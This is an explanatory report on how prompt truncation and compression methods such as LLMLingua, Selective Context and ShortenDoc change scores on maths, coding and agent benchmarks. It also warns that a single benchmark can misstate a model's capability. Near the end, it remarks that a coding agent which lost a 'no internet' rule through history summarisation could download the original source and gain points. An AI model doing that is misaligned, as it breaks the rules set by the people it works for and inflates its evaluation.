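# How Prompt Truncation and Compression Shift LLM Benchmark Scores, and Why One Benchmark Can Mislead About Capability

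## What does it mean to shorten a prompt, and how is the effect measured?

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it. The prompt is all the text it gets for one problem: the instructions, any worked examples, and the problem itself. Models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the companies that sell access to them charge by the token. Prompt compression means shortening the prompt before the model reads it, with the aim of getting an equally good answer. Researchers test whether this works with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems whose answers a program can grade. They shorten the prompts for the same problems to several lengths and compare the scores. Scores usually fall, but how far depends heavily on the benchmark, so a result from one may not hold on another.

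### Why people shorten prompts

Prompts have grown because most techniques that improve a model's answers add text. *LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the growth to worked examples, step-by-step demonstrations and retrieved documents, which can take a prompt past tens of thousands of tokens. Commercial models charge by the token, and *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) lists May 2026 prices from $1 per million tokens read for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to $3 for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the four commercial models it lists, tokens the model writes cost four to eight times as much as tokens it reads. At those rates, deleting 15 tokens from a prompt saves only enough to pay for two to four extra tokens of answer.

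Speed is another motive, though a weaker one than it looks. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues, 2026) reports answers up to 18% faster from models run on the researchers' own hardware, when prompt length, the amount cut and the hardware were well matched. In other cases the time spent compressing cancelled the gain, and two OpenAI models reached over the internet showed no reliable speed-up. Prompts are also shortened because a model can read only so much at once. Some of the models tested in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023) could take no more than 2,048 tokens, so longer documents did not fit.

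Papers use different measures for how much a prompt has been shortened. This report uses the retention ratio, r, which is the share of the prompt that is kept, so cutting a 1,000-token prompt to 300 tokens gives r = 0.3. Johnson (2026), in *Compression Method Matters*, calls this value the compression ratio. Jiang and colleagues, like Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *LLMLingua-2*, call it the compression rate and use "compression ratio" for its inverse, 3.3x. Li and colleagues report the share removed, which is 0.7 for the same cut. A reported value of 0.8 can therefore mean that 80% of the prompt was kept or that 80% was removed. The "20x" in the abstract of *LLMLingua* corresponds to r = 0.05.

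The actual compression ratio can differ from the one a researcher requests. In one example from Li and colleagues' paper, their method dropped half of the phrases but kept 57% of the tokens, because the remaining phrases were longer than average.

### Four ways to cut

Truncation, the crudest way to shorten a prompt, keeps the beginning and deletes the rest. For a prompt of n words, Johnson's rule keeps the first r × n, rounded down. The rule ignores what the words mean, which is partly why Johnson chose it as a worst case that isolates the effect of a word's position.

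Adeyemi and colleagues filter the whole prompt by word class. They use spaCy, a language-processing library, to tag each word with its part of speech, then delete entire classes. Their lightest setting, L1, removes determiners such as "the" and "every", prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to", and modal verbs such as "can". L2 keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers. L3 also removes the verbs, and L4 keeps only the first 15 tokens of what L3 leaves. The filter imitates the "caveman" style that people promote as a way to save tokens.

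Pruning by predictability relies on the idea from information theory that an easily guessed word carries little information. A language model can measure this because, at every point in a text, it gives each possible next token a probability P. The self-information of a token is −log₂ P, measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit and one with probability 1/1024 carries 10. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. It is 2 raised to the power of the average self-information over a stretch of text, so predictable text has low perplexity. If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1/8, the average is 3 bits and the perplexity is 8, as though the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. For a single token, perplexity is 1/P.

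Selective Context, Li and colleagues' method, applies this directly. A small language model computes the self-information of every token, one sentence at a time, and a parser groups the tokens into phrases. The method then adds up the self-information in each phrase, deletes the phrases that fall below a chosen percentile, and keeps the rest in their original order.

Li and colleagues compared Selective Context with deleting text at random. They used BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the wording of the model's answer matches that of its answer to the full text. With a fifth of the text removed, Selective Context scored 0.527 and random deletion 0.437. With four fifths removed, the scores were 0.160 and 0.156. By this measure, at least, using predictability to choose what to delete helps with light cuts but is hardly better than chance for very deep ones.

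LLMLingua adds a budget. Jiang and colleagues split the prompt into instruction, worked examples ("demonstrations") and question, and fix in advance that 85% of the instruction and 90% of the question should survive. The examples absorb the rest of the cut. With L for length in tokens and τ for the share kept, the examples get

τ_dems = (τL − τ_ins L_ins − τ_que L_que) / L_dems.

Suppose a prompt of 2,000 tokens has an instruction of 50, a question of 60 and 1,890 tokens of examples, and the target is r = 0.1, or 200 tokens. The instruction and question, shortened slightly, take up 96.5 of those, so the examples must shrink to about 5% of their length. The program first discards whole examples, keeping those with the highest perplexity. It then goes through the remaining text in 100-token segments and deletes tokens whose perplexity, given the shortened text before them, falls below a threshold.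 Large ratios such as 20x come from prompts like this one, full of repetitive examples, so they are weak evidence about the effect of cutting the question itself.

LLMLingua-2 uses a trained classifier, rather than predictability, to choose which words to keep. Pan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compress meeting transcripts only by deleting words. A matching program labelled each word of the originals as kept or dropped, and the researchers threw out the examples that matched worst. They then trained a small model on these labels. It reads a text in both directions and gives each word a probability of being worth keeping. To shorten a new prompt of N words, the program keeps the r × N words with the highest probabilities, in their original order. Because the model learned from meeting transcripts, it may delete words that an arithmetic problem needs.

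These methods all produce ordinary text that any model can read, though it may be ungrammatical. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) call them hard methods in their survey, *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*. Soft methods instead turn the prompt into numerical vectors, so they can't be used with models that accept only text.

### Janet's ducks

GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, includes one about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. Adeyemi and colleagues print the problem along with its LLMLingua-2 version. The truncated and filtered columns below come from applying the rules by hand to the original problem's 52 words, using each word's standard part of speech.

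| What the clause gives | Full problem | First half (r = 0.5) | Word-class filter (L1) | LLMLingua-2 (target r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs laid | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. | unchanged | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs day. | Janet ducks lay 16 eggs. |
| Eggs eaten | She eats three for breakfast every morning | unchanged | She eats three breakfast morning | eats three breakfast |
| Eggs baked | and bakes muffins for her friends every day with four. | unchanged | bakes muffins her friends day four. | bakes muffins. |
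| Eggs sold | She sells the remainder at the farmers' market daily | She sells | She sells remainder farmers' market daily | sells remainder farmers' market |
| Price | for $2 per fresh duck egg. | deleted | $2 fresh duck egg. | $2 fresh duck egg. |
| Question | How much in dollars does she make every day at the farmers' market? | deleted | How much dollars does she make day farmers' market? | dollars? |

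The L1 filter keeps 36 of the 52 words, including all the information needed for the calculation. Truncation at r = 0.7 also keeps 36 words, but the text stops at "for $2 per", so the model gets all four numbers but not the question. At r = 0.3, the model gets 15 words, and the text stops before it mentions the muffins. L4, the harshest filter setting, produces a text that ends at the first "market" and leaves out the price.

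LLMLingua-2 kept 30 of the 64 tokens, and the words it dropped included "with four". Someone who solved the shortened version carefully would probably answer (16 − 3) × 2 = 26, and the marking program would count that as wrong.

### The three benchmarks

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems, because models at the time still made mistakes on multi-step arithmetic. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the standard solutions take two to eight calculations. A program extracts the final number from the model's response and compares it with the correct answer, but does not score the reasoning.

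HumanEval tests programming with 164 problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote new problems because their model was trained on code from GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises. Each prompt starts with a function signature, the line of Python that names the function and its inputs, followed by a description in English, often with an example or two. One problem asks for a list with every element increased by 1. The model writes the rest of the function, and a program runs it on unit tests, each of which supplies an input and compares the output with the correct one. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and a solution must pass them all.

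The score depends on how good those tests are. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests to the same problems, and almost every pass rate dropped, by as much as 23% for first attempts.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is looser. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, collected 974 short Python tasks from crowdworkers, most described in a single English sentence and each paired with three tests. Their prompt showed the model the tests, but Johnson's printed template leaves them out. It contains general instructions, then the task, then the marker "Code:". The tests call the function by a particular name, so a model that hasn't seen them must guess it, even before the prompt is shortened.

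Some MBPP tasks are also vague at full length, such as one that asks for the number of squares in a rectangle. When Austin and colleagues cleaned up part of the set, their model's pass rate on 100 of the problems rose from 63% to 79%.

The usual measure for code is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n attempts per problem, counting the c attempts that pass, and averaging 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. When k = 1, the term for each problem is c/n. With one attempt per problem, pass@1 is the share of problems the model solves first time, and the same definition works for GSM8K. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

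Models have improved a lot since then. In tests by Adeyemi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each solved 97% of GSM8K when told to reason step by step, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 95%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracks the best scores on the major benchmarks, including GSM8K and HumanEval, from 2020 to 2025, and treats a benchmark as saturated once those scores pass 90%. A saturated benchmark no longer separates the top models, and developers have started leaving such tests out of their published results. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on two older tests, MMLU and MATH-500, though it adds that developers can have other reasons for omitting a score.

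A saturated benchmark is still useful for studying compression, because the model is compared with itself. If a model solves nearly every problem at full length, almost any failure after a cut comes from the cut or from the scoring. The problems are short enough for a reader to see exactly what was removed. They are also cheap to run. In *The Perplexity Paradox*, Johnson (2026) budgeted $1.52 for a planned 9,000 trials on MBPP. However, all three benchmarks have been public since 2021, so a model's training data may include the problems or their answers.

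### What a compression sweep holds fixed and what it records

A compression sweep runs the same problems through the same model at several retention ratios. Everything else should stay the same, including the model version, the accompanying instructions, the output cap (the most tokens the model may write), the temperature and the grading method. Temperature controls randomness, and researchers usually set it to 0 so that the model picks the most likely token each time. The software that runs the sweep is called the test harness. For each answer, the researcher records whether it was right and how many tokens it took. Output expansion is the mean answer length with the shortened prompt divided by the mean answer length with the full one.

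Johnson's truncation study, a simple example, tests three models (DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Large) on MBPP, HumanEval and GSM8K, with r at 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, temperature 0 and a cap of 1,024 tokens. Each combination uses 50 problems, run three times each, for a total of 5,400 calls. Johnson acknowledges that at temperature 0 the repeats mainly check whether the model repeats its answer, so each pass rate is effectively based on 50 problems. One problem changes the pass rate by 2 percentage points, and a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

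The models in Johnson's sweep are also not recent. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) places models on a common scale for maths, with GPT-4 from June 2023 at −1.85, GPT-4o from May 2024 at −1.40, and Qwen3.5-397B, from the first half of 2026, above 1.5. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller version of GPT-4o. Johnson's sweep cannot show how a model as strong as Qwen3.5-397B handles a damaged prompt.

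Adeyemi and colleagues test newer models on far more data, with 11,465 problems per model across five benchmarks, including 1,319 from GSM8K. But they lower the output cap as they shorten the prompt, from 400 tokens for the uncut prompt (L0) to 20 at L4, so a lower score at L4 could come from the shorter prompt, the lower cap, or both.

Even the length of the uncut prompt is uncertain. Johnson gives the average HumanEval prompt as 33 tokens in *Compression Method Matters*, and as both 89 and roughly 200 in *The Perplexity Paradox*. At r = 0.3, a 33-token prompt would keep about 10 tokens, barely enough for a function signature, while a 200-token prompt would keep about 60, which could include much of the description.

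### A score is not a capability

A benchmark score depends on the model, the prompt and the harness. A capability is what the model can do when the prompt states the task fully and the harness marks the answer fairly. Shortening a prompt changes the question, possibly into one that nobody could answer, but leaves the model itself unchanged, so a lower score afterwards is not a loss of capability.

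A benchmark score can misrepresent a model's capability even when the question is not shortened. Adeyemi and colleagues ran the full GSM8K problems twice, with the same 400-token output cap but different instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.1% when asked for step-by-step reasoning and a last line beginning "Answer:", but 36.2% when asked only for an accurate and complete answer. The output cap and the program that looks for the final answer are more likely causes of the drop than a lack of arithmetic ability. OpenAI's older GPT-4o changed little, scoring 91.5% and 89.8% in the same two runs. Anyone who saw only the second set of scores would have concluded that GPT-4o was much better at school maths.

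## How far do scores on coding tests fall?

When a coding prompt loses about 40% of its text, a model's pass rate may fall by two fifths or barely change. Much depends on whether the cut removes the name of the function the model has to write. But agents that work through long coding jobs can often lose most of their history and still do as well as before, partly because they can open the files again.

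### The MBPP sweep

In *The Perplexity Paradox*, Johnson ran MBPP with full prompts and with prompts shortened to five different lengths, with 300 trials at each length. The pass rate fell with each reduction in length, from 54.7% to 3.7%. The last column below gives a code quality score from another analysis in the same paper, which draws on HumanEval and sets the full prompt's score to 1.

| Share of prompt kept (r) | MBPP passes out of 300 | MBPP pass rate | Share of full-prompt rate | Code quality score (HumanEval) |
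|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 164 | 54.7% | 100% | 1.000 |
| 0.7 | 128 | 42.7% | 78% | not given |
| 0.6 | 97 | 32.3% | 59% | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 23.3% | 43% | 0.947 |
| 0.4 | 34 | 11.3% | 21% | 0.740 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 3.7% | 7% | 0.701 |

Johnson concludes from the HumanEval scores that code quality stays at about 99% of its full-prompt level down to r = 0.6 and then drops sharply. On MBPP, however, the models kept only 59% of their full-prompt pass rate at r = 0.6. Removing 30% of the text lowered the pass rate by 12 percentage points, and each further 10% removed lowered it by another 8 to 12. Johnson had predicted that the threshold would hold on MBPP, perhaps at 0.65, and writes that the results confirm it because pass rates rise steadily with r. But a steady rise with no level stretch is evidence against a threshold. Even on HumanEval, the big drop came between 0.5 and 0.4, not just below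 0.6.

This matters in practice because Johnson proposes a compressor that aims for about r = 0.65 on code, stopping earlier if it predicts too much quality loss. Linear interpolation between the neighbouring MBPP results gives a pass rate of about 37.5% at that length, 17 points below the full prompt.

The sweep is also smaller than the 9,000 trials Johnson planned, which were to cover 500 problems at six lengths on three models (Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o-mini). The paper reports 1,800 trials, which would fit 100 problems per model. Two pairs of 95% confidence intervals for neighbouring lengths overlap slightly, although Johnson says that none do. The interval at r = 0.6 runs from 27.3% to 37.8%, while the one at 0.7 starts at 37.2% and the one at 0.5 ends at 28.4%. The fall from 164 passes to 11 is still far too large to be chance.

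### The function's name

*Less is More* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an MBPP task to write a function, `max_product_tuple`, that finds the largest product among the pairs of numbers in a list. If a model has to guess the function's name and writes correct code under `largest_product`, the tests still call `max_product_tuple`. Python then raises a NameError, and the problem counts as unsolved.

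Johnson tested how much of the damage comes from the missing function name by adding the function signature to prompts after compression. The experiment had 488 trials at r = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, half with the signature and half without. Overall, adding the signature raised the pass rate from 5.3% to 39.3% and cut NameErrors from 86.1% to 6.1%. But AssertionErrors, which here mean that the function ran but returned a wrong answer, rose from 1.2% to 46.7%. The missing name had been hiding this second problem, because the tests couldn't find the function to check it.

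When the signature was kept, the amount of description that survived made little difference between r = 0.3 and r = 0.5. The pass rate was 38.3% at r = 0.3, 40.0% at 0.4 and 38.8% at 0.5. But each rate comes from about 80 trials, so a real difference of several points could easily go undetected.

The counts for the three lengths add up to 12 passes in 241 trials without the signature and 94 in 241 with it, but the pooled column has 13 and 96 in 244, which hardly changes the result. A larger discrepancy is that prompts without a signature passed 6.2% of the time at r = 0.5, compared with 23.3% at the same length in the main sweep. A gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance, so the two experiments probably used different problems, models or prompts. With the main sweep's 23.3% as the baseline, the gain from adding the signature at r = 0.5 would be about 15 points instead of 33.

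The experiment also did not test the full prompt with the signature added. If the full prompts did not give the function's name either, the signature supplied new information as well as restoring what compression had removed. The 34-point gain shows that the name matters a great deal on MBPP, but not how many of the points lost in the main sweep came from deleting it.

### Cutting only the description

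Yang and colleagues avoid the missing-name problem by leaving the signature alone and shortening only the docstring, the English description of a Python function. They tested five open models with 1.3 to 9.4 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. The table gives averages of the five open models' individual scores when LLMLingua-2 shortens the docstrings.

| Share of description kept | HumanEval pass rate | MBPP pass rate |
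|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.1% | 45.9% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 45.2% |
| 80% | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| 70% | 52.0% | 42.9% |
| 60% | 42.7% | 40.3% |
| 0% (signature only) | 24.0% | 29.0% |

Yang and colleagues' results reverse Johnson's ordering. With 60% of the description left, their models kept 88% of their full-prompt score on MBPP but only 65% on HumanEval. Johnson's figures at r = 0.6 are 59% for MBPP and 99% for HumanEval, apparently with the same compressor. Protecting the signature could explain why MBPP held up better for Yang and colleagues, but it can't explain HumanEval, where a gentler cut did far more harm. Johnson's quality score may not be a pass rate, and the models differ, but GPT-4o also dropped on HumanEval, from 85.4% to 67.7%, after losing just 30% of each description. The safe zone doesn't appear in other programming languages either, although Johnson says in the abstract that it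 does. Yang and colleagues used the same shortened HumanEval descriptions for C++, Go, Java and JavaScript, and the average pass rate fell by 11 to 13 points in each.

MBPP descriptions contain more padding. Many open with a stock phrase such as "Write a python function to", and deleting it left the average pass rate at 46.2%, slightly above the original 45.9%. In the task about the largest product, the opening "Write a function to" accounts for four of the 17 words. A compressor that deletes those words first looks very safe until it has to delete others.

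Scores can depend more on which words are deleted than on how many. Yang and colleagues' own method, ShortenDoc, ranks the tokens in a description by how much removing them changes its perplexity, and deletes the least important first. After each deletion it checks a small code model's prediction for the first token of the program, and it stops when that prediction begins to shift. With 30% of each HumanEval description deleted, GPT-4o solved 83.5% of the problems using ShortenDoc, 75.0% using Selective Context, 67.7% using LLMLingua-2 and 50.6% when the deletions were random. The prompts were about the same length in all four cases.

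ShortenDoc did worse on the hard part of BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks with long descriptions. Removing 34% of the text lowered GPT-4o's score from 27.7% to 20.3% and the average of the five open models from 11.4% to 6.5%. The descriptions contain little unneeded text, and the function names don't indicate what the code should do because they are all generic, like `func_task`. With no description, none of the open models solved more than 0.7% of the tasks.

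On MBPP, by contrast, the same models solved between 24% and 36% of the tasks from the signature alone. A name like `max_product_tuple` briefly describes the task, and the models may also remember some of the problems from training. To test what the names contribute, Yang and colleagues replaced them with "foo" in prompts that ShortenDoc had already shortened. The average pass rate fell from 44.7% to 38.2% on MBPP and from 65.9% to 60.0% on HumanEval. Most solutions that had passed still did, so the tests must have called "foo" as well. The drop of about six points therefore comes from losing the name's meaning rather than from tests failing to find the function.

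### Vaguer and reworded tasks

Deleting words makes a prompt both shorter and less grammatical. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) separate these effects by rewriting descriptions at different lengths. They had GPT-4.1 write a very detailed description of each problem from its reference solution, then had a smaller model condense it to set word limits. Every prompt kept the function signature and any necessary imports. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, solved 28.0% of HumanEval with no description, 79.9% with up to 50 words, 86.0% with up to 100 and 92.1% with up to 200. With the full description, its score fell to 86.0%, close to its 86.6% on the original prompts.

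So a 100-word summary was enough for HumanEval. Dropping paragraphs from the same detailed descriptions lowered the score much more. With a random 80% of the paragraphs, the model scored 74.7%, lower than with a 50-word summary. A summary can keep the main point of every paragraph, whereas deletion removes some paragraphs entirely.

Harder tasks needed more detailed prompts. Zi and colleagues also used ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programming, including a set of 60 problems that require code for several processors at once. On that set, the same model solved 48.3% from the signature alone, 80.0% with up to 200 words and 96.7% with the full description, but only 66.7% with the benchmark's original prompts. Scores rose partly because the detailed descriptions explain the reference solution step by step, and because the team rewrote any that left this model with a pass rate below 80%. Still,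 a model that scores poorly on parallel programming may do so partly because its prompts lack detail. Longer descriptions probably helped because they more often specified inputs, outputs, edge cases and the steps of the solution.

Rewording a problem can also change the score, even when the content stays the same. In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (2024), Xia, Deng and Zhang used GPT-4 to write a concise and a verbose version of each of the 164 HumanEval problem descriptions, then tested 51 models. Models trained to follow instructions lost an average of 4.0% of their score with the concise wording and 3.4% with the verbose wording, while models without that training gained 2.1% and 0.5%. Because both versions hurt the instruction-trained models about equally, the cause is probably unfamiliar wording rather than length. Xia and colleagues suspect that these models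 were overfitted to HumanEval's exact text. Their table lists the same average length for the original, concise and verbose problems, which can't be right, so it is unclear how much shorter the concise problems are.

A few per cent is small next to the losses from LLMLingua-2, which suggests that most of those losses come from missing information. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) defines an incomplete task as one that fails to specify what should happen for every class of input that could occur. A compressor can easily create such a task by deleting, for example, the clause about empty lists or negative numbers. The remaining text may still read well, but the model has to guess how the code should handle those inputs.

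In real work, the best response to an incomplete task is often a question. *HumanEvalComm* (2024) tests for this with HumanEval descriptions edited by hand to be incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent, so that a good programmer would ask for clarification before coding. An ordinary compression sweep gives no credit for such questions. A response that requests the function name fails the tests, just as nonsense would, while a lucky guess passes.

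### Code from whole repositories

HumanEval and MBPP prompts are short, so compressing them saves little money. Compression saves more when a model has to write code for an existing project and the prompt includes many of the project's files. The compressor can then shorten those files and leave the task itself intact.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried eight methods in *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks*, using 100 Python and 100 Java problems and Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They compared each result with the scores the models got with the full project context and with none. They measured similarity to the reference code and exact matches but did not run unit tests, so a correct solution written in another way would score poorly.

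When the models had to write whole functions, token pruning soon removed most of the benefit of the context. On Python, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.3% similarity with the full context and 20.3% with none. It scored 23.1% when LLMLingua kept a little over a quarter of the context. Feng and colleagues report that the LLMLingua family reaches the no-context level somewhere between r = 0.14 and r = 0.08. The exact point is uncertain because the no-context scores they quote there are for the larger model, but the graph's caption names the smaller one.

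A model can also score lower with damaged context than with none. When the 3-billion-parameter model had to fill in missing Python code, it scored 27.6 on BLEU with no project files and 25.7 with files that LLMLingua had pruned. Feng and colleagues blame the loss of indentation, which Python uses to mark where a block of code begins and ends. The pruned files still helped a little in Java, which marks blocks with braces.

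Some scores went up. A soft method, which uses vectors instead of text, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score on the same Python task from 32.2 to 41.3 at r = 0.25. Feng and colleagues argue that the vectors filter out irrelevant code. They may be right, but some of the gain could come from training, because they trained the compressor on more than 10,000 examples from the same benchmark and the model that read the full text had no such training.

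*LongCodeZip* (2025) describes a method that keeps the prompt as plain text but uses the structure of the code to decide what to cut. It ranks whole functions by their relevance to the instruction, discards the least relevant, and then trims blocks within the rest. This should lower the risk of keeping a function's body without its name.

### Agents with trimmed histories

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads a file, runs a command or edits code, then uses the output to decide what to do next. Each output becomes part of the next prompt, so the history can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Trimming this history saves money, and scores change much less than in the MBPP sweep.

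*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of trimming an agent's history on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from software projects on GitHub. Masking replaces tool outputs more than ten steps old with a short placeholder, but keeps the task and all of the agent's reasoning and actions. Summarising has a model condense the older steps into a running summary. "Thinking" in the table means the model reasons at length before it acts.

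| Model | Full history | Old outputs masked | Older steps summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five set-ups. Solve rates rose in three set-ups and fell in two, but most of the differences are within the margin of error of about four points. Lindenbauer and colleagues write that neither masking nor summarizing significantly reduces the solve rate, but their table marks two falls as significant. Both are for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, which lost 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries. Someone who tested only the other Gemini set-up would have concluded that trimming helps.

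More recent models show a similar pattern, but only down to a certain limit. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that waits until the history reaches a set size and then cuts it by fixed rules. The method keeps the task description and the latest steps in full, drops tool outputs longer than 500 characters, and reduces each earlier command to a short record that the agent can use to run it again. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the open model Kimi K2.6 solved 59.2% of tasks with its full history, 61.4% with a limit of either 32,000 or 16,000 tokens, and 50.0% with a limit of 8,000. At the 16,000-token limit, the cost per task was less than half of the cost with the full history.

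The small rise is within the variation between runs, so it is safer to treat the score as unchanged. Summaries scored lower than the fixed rules at every limit, at 58.4%, 55.5% and 43.0%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an agent given a mostly correct summary is less likely to reopen the files, so it misses what the summary left out.

The timing of compression may also matter. In *AutoCompact* (2026), an agent whose history was compressed whenever it reached a fixed length scored 1.6% lower on SWE-bench Verified than an agent that kept its full history, and 0.9% lower on a related benchmark. An agent trained to choose when to compress scored 9.2% and 5.0% higher than the full-history agent. It had also learned from corrected examples of how to continue after compression, so better timing may not account for the whole gain.

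*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest tasks. Agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt software from scratch and trained small language models, and a summary replaced the history whenever it reached a limit, which was set between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest limit, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every limit. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. That test used only three papers with two runs each, so these averages are rough.

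Salle and colleagues attribute the flat scores to the agent's ability to recover lost information. Its code and notes are still on disk after the history is gone, so it can reopen them. A model that has lost the function name from an MBPP prompt cannot look it up.

Rules that exist only in the conversation have no such backup. The software-building test, ProgramBench, starts with three rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. The score is the share of tests the finished program passes, so an agent that forgot the internet ban would not lose points for it, and could gain points by downloading the original source code. In records of real programmers working with agents, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions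 on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

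## How far do scores on maths tests fall?

The term "GSM8K compression" covers two different experiments. Some researchers shorten only the worked examples that come before the question, and scores hardly change even when they delete 95% of that text. Others shorten the question itself, and deleting half of it can lower a model's score by more than 40 percentage points.

### Shortening the worked examples

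In 2023, researchers often showed a model several problems solved step by step before asking it a GSM8K question. Jiang and colleagues used LLMLingua to shorten such a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Pan and colleagues later ran the same test with LLMLingua-2. The model solved 78.9% of the problems with the full examples, which took up 2,366 tokens, and 48.8% with no examples.

| Length after shortening | LLMLingua | LLMLingua-2 | Selective Context |
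|---|---|---|---|
| About 450 tokens | 79.1% | 79.1% | 54.0% |
| 171 to 218 tokens | 77.4% | 77.8% | 53.0% |
| 117 to 157 tokens | 77.3% | not given | 44.2% |

The test set has 1,319 problems, so the small rise at 450 tokens amounts to three more correct answers. With LLMLingua's strongest cut, to 117 tokens, the model solved 20 fewer problems. The "20x" in the paper's abstract comes from this result.

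The 20x compression figure leaves out the question. The table lists the prompt without examples as 11 tokens long, which is too short to hold a GSM8K question. These questions average 64 tokens by Adeyemi and colleagues' count, and adding 64 tokens to both the original and compressed lengths turns 20x into about 13x. LLMLingua probably left the questions almost untouched. Its preset keeps 90% of each question and gives the questions any tokens that the examples don't use, and a prompt printed in the paper ends with the question intact. Jiang and colleagues also tried a version that compressed every part of the prompt at the same rate. It still scored 73.6% at 5x, which would be hard to explain if it had cut the questions to a fifth of their length.

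The printed prompt also helps to explain why scores fall so little. Its one worked example is about Sam, who buys and resells highlighter pens. LLMLingua reduced the step "He bought 12 * 30 = 360 highlighters in total" to "He 2 3ters in". GPT-3.5-Turbo then read an intact question about a bakery and correctly worked out a bill of $694, which required no facts about highlighters. At most, the example showed the model how to set out an answer by working through the steps and finishing with "The answer is".

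The example's printed solution was wrong even before compression. Sam buys 12 boxes of 30 pens at $10 a box. He repacks five boxes into packs of six pens, which he sells for $3 each, and sells the other pens at three for $2. The five boxes hold 150 pens, enough for 25 packs, which sell for $75. The remaining 210 pens sell for $140. The 12 boxes cost $120, so his profit is $95. The printed answer is $115 because the solution treats the five boxes as holding six pens each. GPT-3.5-Turbo did well on the benchmark anyway, which suggests that the details of the examples matter little.

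Worked examples also repeat each other. A single uncut example of 422 tokens gave a score of 77.1%, so most of the reduction in length comes from dropping the other examples. Pruning individual tokens raised the score by about two points at a similar length.

Badly damaged examples can do harm. When Selective Context cut the prompt to 157 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower than it did with no examples. On the bakery question, the model multiplied the price of a dozen donuts by the number of individual donuts instead of the number of dozens.

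Jiang and colleagues also overstate how much the compressed examples help. They report that their shortest prompt scores 51.55 points higher than a prompt with no examples, but the scores in their table differ by 28.58 points.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. In Adeyemi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 solved about 90% of GSM8K with no examples in the prompt, so a user of either model could save more tokens by deleting the examples than by compressing them.

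### Shortening the question

Adeyemi and colleagues also applied LLMLingua-2 to the questions, keeping about half of each. The three models they tested then scored between 20% and 35%, far below the 79% that Pan and colleagues reported for compressed examples. Adeyemi and colleagues point out that LLMLingua-2 was not designed for short questions. On the full questions, GPT-4o had scored 89.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, 77.4%. The third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had scored only 36.2% on the full questions, probably because of how the answers were scored, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of compression.

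Removing even small words lowers scores more when they come from the question than when they come from the worked examples. Jiang and colleagues removed common words such as "the" and "of" from the worked examples in their prompt, and the score fell by 2.6 points. When Adeyemi and colleagues removed similar words from the questions (their L1 setting), GPT-4o's score fell by 15 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 31.

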